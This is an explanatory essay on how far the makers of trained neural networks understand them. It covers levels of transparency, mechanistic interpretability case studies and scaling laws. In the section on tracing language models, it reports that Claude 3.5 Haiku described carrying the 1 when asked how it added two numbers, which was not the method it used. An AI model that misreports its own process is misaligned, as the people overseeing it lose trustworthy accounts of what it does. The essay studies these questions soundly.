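The argument shows that a network must contain a great deal of information, but the network might still use that information in a simple way. A city's telephone directory holds hundreds of thousands of numbers that follow from no principle, yet anyone can learn in a minute how to look one up. Similarly, a network might apply countless facts about balloons, dogs and chairs by the same short method. This objection is harder to apply to Go, since nobody knows how to separate what a good player knows from what the player does with it.

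Some networks do have a compact description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already asked what it would mean to understand a network if one knew every connection, every neuron's behaviour, the learning rule and the whole history of training. One of its examples is an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe what all the neurons are doing. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording distrust this comparison because atoms are interchangeable and retain little trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique. The example network was also linear, meaning that the effects of its inputs add up, so it was far simpler than any network that plays Go.

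Training can even make a network simpler. When a network goes from memorising its examples to answering new ones, as the addition network did, measures of its internal complexity typically fall, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). This shows that training does not always produce an incompressible network. It is weaker evidence against Lillicrap and Kording, because researchers have mostly observed the change on small tasks such as modular addition, which have a short rule for the network to find.

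Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day invent a language for describing trained networks briefly. They suggest a demanding test: people should be able to use the language to write a strong Go player directly, with no training. Anyone who could do that would be back in the position of Benzon's programmer. Less complete knowledge can still be useful. The opponent who sets the trap knows one fact about the chess engine's procedure and need not be able to write an engine.

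### Three kinds of transparency and four questions

Marr's scheme gives little detail about the stage between a procedure and the hardware, where programmers do most of their work. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes this stage more closely. On her account, functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

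Cosmologists knew which model two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the packages' results, they found coding errors that their colleagues had not noticed. The cosmologists had known the algorithm but not everything about how the code implemented it. Some faults also appear only when a program runs. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, and nobody could find that error by reading the program.

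Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. Makers know the first, but even if they trace every step of a small trained network, they cannot say what method those steps carry out. She concludes that they lack functional transparency. She finds the same lack in some hand-written climate models, which have accumulated local fixes as Weizenbaum's patchworks did.

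Whether a gap in knowledge matters depends on who has it. Zednik adds *how* and *where* to his questions of *what* and *why*, and matches them to the people who deal with a system. His example is a program that estimates whether someone will repay a loan. The clerk who types in the details asks what the program does, and has to know, for example, that the year of birth has to be entered first. The employee who decides on the loan asks why, and needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. Rejected applicants also ask why, since they want to know which facts about them counted, but like the clerk and the employee, they don't have to look inside the program.

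The program's creators ask how it reaches its estimate, because they have to repair and improve it. It would help them to learn, for example, that the program had formed a category resembling "foolhardy" and marked down the people in it. They may also ask where a step takes place in the hardware. Zednik says in the body of the paper that examiners, such as regulators, ask why, but in the conclusion he says they ask how. An inspector looking for discrimination might well need both answers.

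| What someone may know | Who most needs it, according to Zednik | Hand-written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task (Marr's computational level) | Clerks, decision-makers, applicants | The makers chose it, and wrote the code to match | The makers chose it, but the network may have learned a different one |
| The procedure (algorithmic level; functional transparency) | Creators | Somebody normally knew it, though years of local fixes can obscure it | The makers know the training procedure but not the learned one |
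| How the parts carry out the procedure (structural transparency) | Creators | Names and modules help; very large programs are still hard to map | The makers know each unit's arithmetic but not what it contributes |
| What happened in one run (run transparency; implementational level) | Creators, and people who care which country processes their data | Engineers can record the inputs, the steps and the hardware | Engineers can do the same, and can save the value of every unit |

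The trained network compares well in the last row and badly in the two above it. Zednik concludes that there are many black box problems rather than one, and that researchers can already solve some of them for some people. That conclusion is more reassuring for the clerk than for the engineer. Makers of a newly trained network cannot answer the question he assigns to creators, so anyone who holds that they understand some levels concedes a good deal to Benzon.

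Makers can often correct a network without knowing how it recognises things. Creel describes how Google researchers had an image-recognition network produce pictures of dumbbells. The pictures included forearms and biceps, perhaps because few of the training images showed a dumbbell that nobody was lifting. Engineers usually fix such a fault, she writes, by retraining the network, in this case with pictures of dumbbells on their own. To do so, they have to know what was missing from the data.

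### Whether a network has a procedure of its own

All this assumes that the network contains a procedure for someone to know. Perhaps people read procedures into networks as they see faces in clouds. The philosopher John Searle gave an extreme version of this worry in 1990, when he claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If he was right, a network follows any procedure that an analyst looks for in it.

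The usual reply is that a procedure also has to fit what would happen if something changed. A machine that multiplies by 6 might double a number and then triple the result, or triple first and then double. Both methods turn 7 into 42, but the first produces 14 on the way and the second produces 21. Suppose an engineer finds a 14 inside the machine and changes it to 15. If the machine doubles first, the answer should become 45. An engineer who gets 45 has learned something about the machine that does not depend on how anyone describes it. Searle's wall would fail this test, because nobody could disturb its molecules and get the change in the document that WordStar would have made.

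Networks are harder to test, because nobody knows in advance where to look for the 14. Zednik discusses an attempt by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, who studied networks that work out sums with brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. One strategy completes the inner brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another keeps a running total and switches plus and minus where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Just after reading the 3 in the sum, a network that completes brackets should hold −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The team trained other networks to read such values from the activity of the first ones, and the readings fitted the running total better.

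The analysts contributed a lot to this result. Zednik observes that the method works only for people who already have a detailed idea of the programs a network might be running. A network that used some third strategy might still have matched the running total fairly well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that reading a value from a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it. If someone threw the letters of a word into a pond, a sophisticated enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not be using it. To find out whether the network uses the value, engineers would have to change it and see whether the answer changed, as with the 14, and Zednik doubts that these readings show them how to make such a change. Still, although the analysts supplied the two hypotheses, the network's activity determined which one fitted the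 measurements better.

A network need not use a single procedure, though. Hand-written chess engines often play the opening from a stored list and search after that, and a network could likewise use different methods for different positions, or several at once. People can also describe a procedure correctly in more or less detail. "It looks ahead", "it looks three moves ahead" and "it looks three moves ahead and then counts the pieces" may all be true of the same engine. It would therefore be more accurate to treat the middle level as many separate claims than as one fact that makers either know or don't. This makes the three-level picture less tidy, but it also means makers can learn part of a network's procedure without learning all of it.

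### The dispute without the word "understand"

Calling a system "partly understood" may only rename the dispute unless one specifies which part is understood. People partly understood aspirin before Vane explained how it works, and the staff who worked on the patchwork programs Weizenbaum described partly understood those programs. Counting the levels someone knows doesn't show how much they understand either. A player who knows the engine's task and its chip, but not its algorithm, knows two of Marr's three levels and is no closer to beating it.

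In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for finding out how much of a dispute is about words. He starts from a story by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People agree about every movement but argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They disagree only about whether "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal or passing its front, sides and back. To test a less obvious case, Chalmers forbids the disputed word and its synonyms, then asks whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal. Otherwise it probably was, unless the language has no other words for the matter.

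He also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered ones. Let understanding₁ be knowledge of a network's task, architecture and arithmetic, and let understanding₂ be the ability to say by what procedure it gets from a question to an answer. Guest and colleagues say makers have understanding₁. Amodei says his company's engineers lack understanding₂ when a model chooses one word over another. Both statements can be true, so this part of the dispute is verbal, and distinguishing levels settles it. The word "opacity" is similarly ambiguous. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that it can refer to a property of AI systems or to the situation of the people trying to know about them.

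Some of the dispute survives, however. If nobody may say "understand", "opaque", "black box" or "mystery", people still disagree about at least four matters of fact:

- **Whether trained networks follow procedures that people can state briefly.** Lillicrap and Kording doubt it for difficult tasks, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can grasp the algorithms of networks that generalise.
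- **How many of these procedures researchers have found, and how much of a network's behaviour they account for.** Benzon and Smithers ended up disagreeing mainly about this.
- **How far the training data determines what a network will do with new inputs.** Guest and colleagues compare networks to databases, which suggests that little else remains to be discovered. The two staircase networks had the same data and responded differently to worn switches.
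- **Whether makers who know only how they trained a network can predict and change its behaviour as well as they could if they knew its procedure.** The dumbbell example suggests that they can sometimes correct a fault without that knowledge, but a single fault is not much to go on.

People also disagree about how much makers ought to know before others rely on what they have made, and no experiment will settle that. Here the choice of words does matter. Chalmers remarks that whether people count an act as "torture" can greatly affect their attitude to it, even when a philosopher could separate the senses of the word. Saying "Nobody understands these systems" also affects customers and regulators. Guest and colleagues object partly to those effects, and their objection could be sound even if they are wrong on all four questions of fact.

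## Whether the procedure inside a trained network can be recovered

Benzon and Smithers ended up disagreeing about how much anyone had learned by studying trained networks. Researchers call this kind of study mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. If it succeeds, it provides the algorithmic-level account that makers of a newly trained network lack.

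Olah reportedly compares recovering a network's procedure to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which a machine has translated from the programmer's text into basic instructions. Engineers have long done this with software whose original text they don't have. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a compiled program usually keeps some of the divisions its programmer made, and nobody can count on finding such divisions in a network.

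### How the addition network adds

Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network they had trained to add modulo 113 and found that it handles numbers as angles. Its method is like a dial with 113 marks and a hand that starts at mark 0 and moves 14 marks for every unit in a number. To add 100 and 50, the hand moves 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks, and then 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. It ends at mark 66. The number 37, which is 150 modulo 113, would also put the hand there, since 37 × 14 is 518, or four full turns and 66 marks. Going round the dial removes every multiple of 113, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting it.

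The network holds the hand's position as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle, which measure how far across and how far up the tip is. Adding angles in this form takes multiplication, by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar rule gives the sine. On Nanda and colleagues' account, the attention heads and hidden units compute these combinations approximately, and the last layer compares the result with the hand position of each possible answer c. The main network uses five such dials, on which the hand moves k = 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks per unit. Leaving aside that some dials count for more than others, the score of an answer is a sum of five terms:

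score(c) = the sum, over the five values of k, of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of full turns. With a = 100, b = 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle on every dial is 2πk, or k full turns. For any other answer c, the cosine is below 1 on all five dials.

| Marks per unit (k) | Answer 37 | Answer 38 | Answer 45 |
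|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

The table shows why relying on one dial would be risky. On the first dial, 45 is one mark away from 37 and scores almost as well, but the other dials separate them. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, total only about 2.6.

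The researchers could have read the formula into the numbers even though it fitted, so they tested it by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its scores, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest only added error. They also replaced the output of each of the 433 hidden units, out of 512, that best fitted their account with the value of a short trigonometric formula. The error rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. These tests work like changing the 14 to a 15 inside the multiplying machine, because a wrong account would have predicted the wrong effects.

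Once the team understood the procedure, they could also trace how it had formed during training. It developed steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still failed on most pairs outside its training set and its answers showed no progress. But the team knew which frequencies to look for only because they had examined the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when its answers on those pairs would improve.

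After 2023, it was hard to maintain that nobody understands the inner workings of this network. People can explain from what happens inside it why it answers 37, and they can predict what removing a dial will do. They also know that changing it to modulo 97 would mean redrawing every dial with 97 marks, though training a new network would still be easier. The result gives less support to the view that makers understand a network because they built it. Nanda and colleagues could not tell from the choices they made before training that the network would use trigonometry, so they had to investigate, much as Smithers had said engineers do.

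### Clocks, pizzas and later corrections

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar networks trained to add modulo 59 can learn different methods. One network had ordinary attention heads, which learn how much to take from each position in the input. In the other, the researchers fixed the attention so that it treated all positions alike. They concluded that the ordinary network added angles, a method they named the Clock, and that the altered one used another method, which they named the Pizza.

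The Pizza method also places each number on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, this point falls on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The method cannot determine the sum when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre, where all the lines cross. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

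Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. When they left the altered network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and its errors were concentrated at particular differences between the two inputs, as the Pizza account predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. They also found networks that seemed to use both methods side by side.

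The two networks had the same task and data, but a modest change in design had apparently led to a different method. This was a problem for anyone who hoped to infer a network's procedure from its makers' choices, and for researchers who hoped that what they learned from one network would apply to the next.

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly in Montreal, argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the difference was largely superficial. They describe both methods as versions of one plan, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about how separate remainders can identify a number. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Addition modulo 113 can't be split into smaller problems in exactly this way, because 113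 is prime, but the dials do something close to it. The dial with 14 marks per unit gives a shortlist, with 37 at the top, then 29 and 45, then 21 and 53. Every other dial gives a different shortlist, and only 37 is at the top of them all. They also found that the number of dials grows slowly, with the logarithm of the modulus.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They studied all the units tuned to one frequency as a group rather than singly. In both the Clock network and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in what these units received. Plotted in those two dimensions, the inputs to the units formed the same disc in both networks, the shape produced by combining two positions on a circle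 directly. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof rests on assumptions about how training sets the units, which they support with measurements on many networks.

Researchers have revised their account of one of the simplest networks anyone has studied, at least twice in three years. The circles and the handful of frequencies survived each time. The dispute was over the middle step, in which the network combines the two numbers. The corrections came from people who could download the same weights and measure them again. This is how an investigation ought to go, though a sceptic could say that people who get such a small network wrong have little hope with a large one. The revisions are also a reason to be cautious about the word "fully", which Nanda and colleagues used to describe their own analysis.

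Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but researchers who looked for a few clean frequencies in them found a jumble of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the jumble came from the method of analysis, which suits addition. Multiplication turns into addition if one replaces each number by an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Once the analysis sorts the numbers by exponent, a few clean frequencies appear. Lillicrap and Kording had allowed that someone might invent a better language for describing trained networks. Exponents provide one here, though multiplication modulo a prime is much simpler than Go.

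### A chip that people had designed

Researchers studying the addition network already knew the task perfectly and had mathematics that happened to fit it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show what can happen without such a guide. They took the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A small team designed it, and engineering students learn how such chips work. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of brain research would have revealed any of this.

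Jonas and Kording had better data on the chip than any neuroscientist has on a brain. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the circuits under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. They had then used this map to build a simulation that gave the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a kind of behaviour.

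First they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neurologist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred mattered to some games but not to others. These transistors carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happened to need at that moment, but an incautious researcher could have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

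Next they recorded when each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. Some transistors followed the brightness closely, although none of the five they display is directly connected to it. When they summarised the activity of the whole chip, they did find the clock signal that keeps the parts in step and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

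The study weakens any argument that complete access brings understanding. Jonas and Kording could read and alter everything in the chip, as the makers of a network can, and their methods still missed an organisation that was certainly there. The chip is therefore a nearly ideal example for the view that people may know the bottom level of a system without knowing the middle one. The study also shows that a result is not reliable just because it came from an intervention, since disabling a transistor is an intervention and it pointed to the wrong conclusion.

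Removing frequencies worked for the addition network because Nanda and colleagues were testing whether it followed a specific procedure, whereas Jonas and Kording removed parts to see what would happen. It also helped that the network did only one thing. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and they expect that a correct guess about its structure would be fairly easy to test. Their study shows that respected methods can produce a lot of orderly data and very little understanding. Chips are still open to outside investigation, since the enthusiasts recovered the wiring without the designers' help.

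### Tracing what a language model does

Language models use the same weights for a vast number of tasks, so in this respect they are more like the chip than the addition network. The best-known attempt to trace their computations is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because single units respond to mixtures of things, they trained a second set of components to imitate the model's units, with only a few components active at a time. There were about 30 million of these components, called features, and many stand for something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the active features and their influence on one another.

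They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output Sacramento. It had evidently computed the state as an intermediate step, which nobody could have told from the answer alone.

To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used.

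Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe are the successes, and even for these they think the graphs capture only a fraction of what the model does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) adds that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads take information from one place rather than another, and that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. A deeper worry is that the graphs may partly reflect the components the researchers brought in rather than the model's own mechanisms. Amodei's statement that his engineers do not know "at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses a word therefore needs qualifying, because for some words in some prompts they now know a fair part of the reason.

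Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to be easier to read from the start. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each unit had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, replacing the output of each removed part with its average value. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model of similar ability.

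In one task, the model has to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. The circuit for this task follows a procedure that a programmer might have written. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model produces the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

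Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among 40 pieces they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Anyone who understands this can predict that the model will close only one bracket when a long enough list needs two. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model made the mistake. They also caused an error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits the team had never analyzed.

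This is about the best evidence so far that knowing the procedure adds something to knowing the task and the training. The makers knew that the model was supposed to close brackets, so they would have expected it to close them on long lists too, but they learned otherwise by reading the circuit. The explanation meets de Regt's criterion rather well, since one can see without calculating any weights that averaging over a longer text will weaken the signal.

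*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, and that this is far less true of ordinary models. Some weights in these specially made networks can apparently be explained without retracing the entire learning process, contrary to Petricek's claim that explaining one weight would require this.

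Models of this kind need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the leading systems. They had not managed to keep the models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's time. So makers can have a more intelligible network if they decide in advance to accept these limits, but the models that people use are not of this kind.

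To study ordinary models, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing one and learned a translation between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second attempt, involving colons at the ends of lines, had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

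### When many explanations fit one network

A procedure that matches a network's answers and survives interventions may still not be *the* procedure inside it, because others could pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this possibility in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, the function by which two switches control a staircase light.

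The researchers first looked for parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. For each part, they counted the ways of reading its units as logical steps such as "and" and "or" that were consistent with how the units behaved. They found an average of 535.8 per part, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two ways to compute exclusive or and searching the network for places that might implement each one. Both ways fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, even when the researchers tested the fit by altering values inside the network.

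The same set of numbers can support two readings. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both switches are down, 1 when one is up and 2 when both are up. An analyst who treats any output above 0 as "yes" will say the unit detects whether at least one switch is up. Another, who treats only 2 as "yes", will say it detects whether both are up. Both are right about the numbers, but they will describe different procedures.

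As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The search through working parts did not end with exactly one reading for any of the networks. The count fell as networks had to learn more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues concede that language models differ drastically from their toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the multiple readings to disappear at larger scale should show why.

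Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same procedure in different units. If a firm has two identical copies of its tax tables, two auditors may trace the same payslip through different copies without either misunderstanding the payroll. The history of the addition network also shows that apparently rival methods can turn out to be versions of a single plan. But in cases like the staircase light, two different procedures pass the same tests.

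Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. They require an explanation to match what happens at each stage inside the network, as well as its final answers. This requirement is sensible because it rules out explanations that reach the right result by the wrong route. Yet Méloux and colleagues also compared internal stages, and many explanations still passed. Better tests might eliminate some of them, just as inputs of 0.6, such as worn switches might produce, distinguished the two staircase networks when ordinary inputs could not. Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help, because simplicity did not single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

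Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Physicists can describe a planet's motion in two ways, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they understand the motion no less for having both. Likewise, an engineer who wants to predict or correct a network can use any explanation that reliably allows this. The averaging account of the bracket circuit predicted a failure that the team then observed, and it would have been just as useful if another account had predicted it too. But uniqueness matters to someone who wants to know whether a network is *really* looking ahead in chess, or really deceiving its user. If two accounts pass every available test and only one of them involves looking ahead, the chess question has no answer yet.

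Some of the small networks yielded no valid interpretation under these methods. This means that not every explanation fits every system, so the study does not support Searle's claim about his wall. It does undermine confidence in one good explanation when no one has looked for others.

### Explanations too large to grasp

A correct explanation can also be too long to be useful, as the formula for a whole language model would be. A shorter description does not always help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the document it contains but no easier to read.

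The successes so far involve short explanations. Five dials explain how the addition network works, and nine connections explain how a model handles quotation marks. Circuits in ordinary language models can be far larger. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier method that explained a model's behaviour with thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections. Reading 200,000 connections at one a second would take more than two days without a break, and the reader would understand the procedure no better than the person who spent a year checking the addition network's sums.

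Even the small circuits are not cleanly separated from the rest of the network. The bracket circuit uses six channels inside the model, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Parts that the team left out of their description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task it performs. They expect their technique to produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" for more capable models, and they think such models might do difficult things in ways that no simple description captures. Lillicrap and Kording expressed much the same doubt in 2019, arguing from the nature of the tasks.

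People understand large written programs by studying one part at a time. This works for a network only if training has produced separate parts. The sparse models are encouraging, because forcing weights to zero led to smaller and more separate circuits. In ordinary models, the same units serve many purposes, and an account of one behaviour may be wrong once another becomes active.

Time is a further obstacle. At one circuit a day, a researcher would need over 2,700 years to explain a million of them. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that other AI systems may have to do much of this work. Those systems could produce many correct explanations, but a person given a one-page summary of a circuit with 200,000 connections has to trust the system that wrote it. In Creel's terms, somebody would have to check that the summary describes the algorithm the network follows, and knowledge of that algorithm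 is what people lacked in the first place.

Gao and colleagues suggest a more modest plan: training a sparse model to match a leading system only on a narrow range of important cases, such as those in which the system might deceive someone or refuse a request. The makers would then understand only a few parts of the procedure. They would have to know beforehand which behaviours deserve attention and make sure that the sparse model reaches its answers in the same way as the original system.

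## How far makers can foresee and direct what they train

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work out one small circuit, and the companies that train leading models do not wait for such explanations. They rely on predicting things about a model before they train it and on changing it through further training. In principle, makers could predict and change a model well without knowing any of the procedures inside it.

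### Predicting the average error

Makers can predict a language model's loss better than almost anything else about it. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Its loss on each token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and makers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

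A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained, so that they can predict the loss of a larger one. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict every next word. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind fitted the five constants to several hundred training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then compared DeepMind's existing model Gopher with a smaller one, Chinchilla, that would learn from far more text:

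| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from having too few weights (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from having too little data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The scaling formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues implied that Gopher was too large for its data. They trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more data, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and by this estimate the two models used about the same amount of computation. The scaling formula's constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest, since Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted part of the data in 2024 and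 got noticeably different values.

The scaling law does well on de Regt's criterion for an intelligible theory. Anyone who reads it can see, without calculating, that each additional billion weights will help less than the last, and that no number of weights makes up for a shortage of text. Makers of language models can therefore reason with a theory of their product. But the theory covers only the average error, and they found it by measuring finished models, not by working out what happens inside them.

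OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its researchers fitted a similar formula, with computation as the only variable, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, they made a very close prediction of its final loss on the company's own code.

Other teams have found this hard to repeat with little compute. Two of the most influential studies contradict each other. OpenAI's researchers concluded in 2020 that the number of weights should grow much faster than the data, while Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on the settings of the training procedure, such as the learning rate, to which small models are very sensitive. They trained models of 4 to 34 million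 weights with many randomly chosen settings. When they used the best of 4 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With the best of 64 they saw one, and with the best of 256 it was accurate. The choice of settings mattered less for larger models. About 8 per cent of settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million weights, and 28 per cent did at 134 million.

Even the makers' most reliable predictions depend on much trial and error. An engineer who wants to predict how a large model will turn out has to train hundreds of small ones first.

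### From the average error to particular abilities

Customers care about what a model can do, which its loss does not directly measure. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 already showed that this can be hard to predict. The company predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But the report also described a task in which a model must judge whether someone made a wise decision about a bet, given the odds and regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, so a simple extrapolation would have suggested that GPT-4 would fail badly, but it got nearly every question right.

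*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes as the loss falls. After a suitable transformation, the results fitted a straight line closely in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

Narrower predictions have gone better. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the prompt to the formula, and reports accurate predictions for versions of two models in Meta's Llama 2 family. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the records of other models' training. The network uses a model's results so far to forecast that model's later accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard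 curve. It also worked on model families and tasks missing from its training data.

This helps makers predict how a system will turn out but hardly helps them explain why, since they would be using one learned system to predict another. The method also needs measurements from early in the training run, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without any.

The small-scale study relies on another regularity, which Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025. Models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differed. If this holds generally, the data and the loss together determine what a model can do, which would support Guest and colleagues' emphasis on the data. But an engineer who knows the data and the loss still has to test the model to find out which abilities it has.

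All these forecasts cover tasks that people have already written down and scored, so makers cannot use them to foresee behavior that nobody has thought to measure.

### What training on insecure code changed

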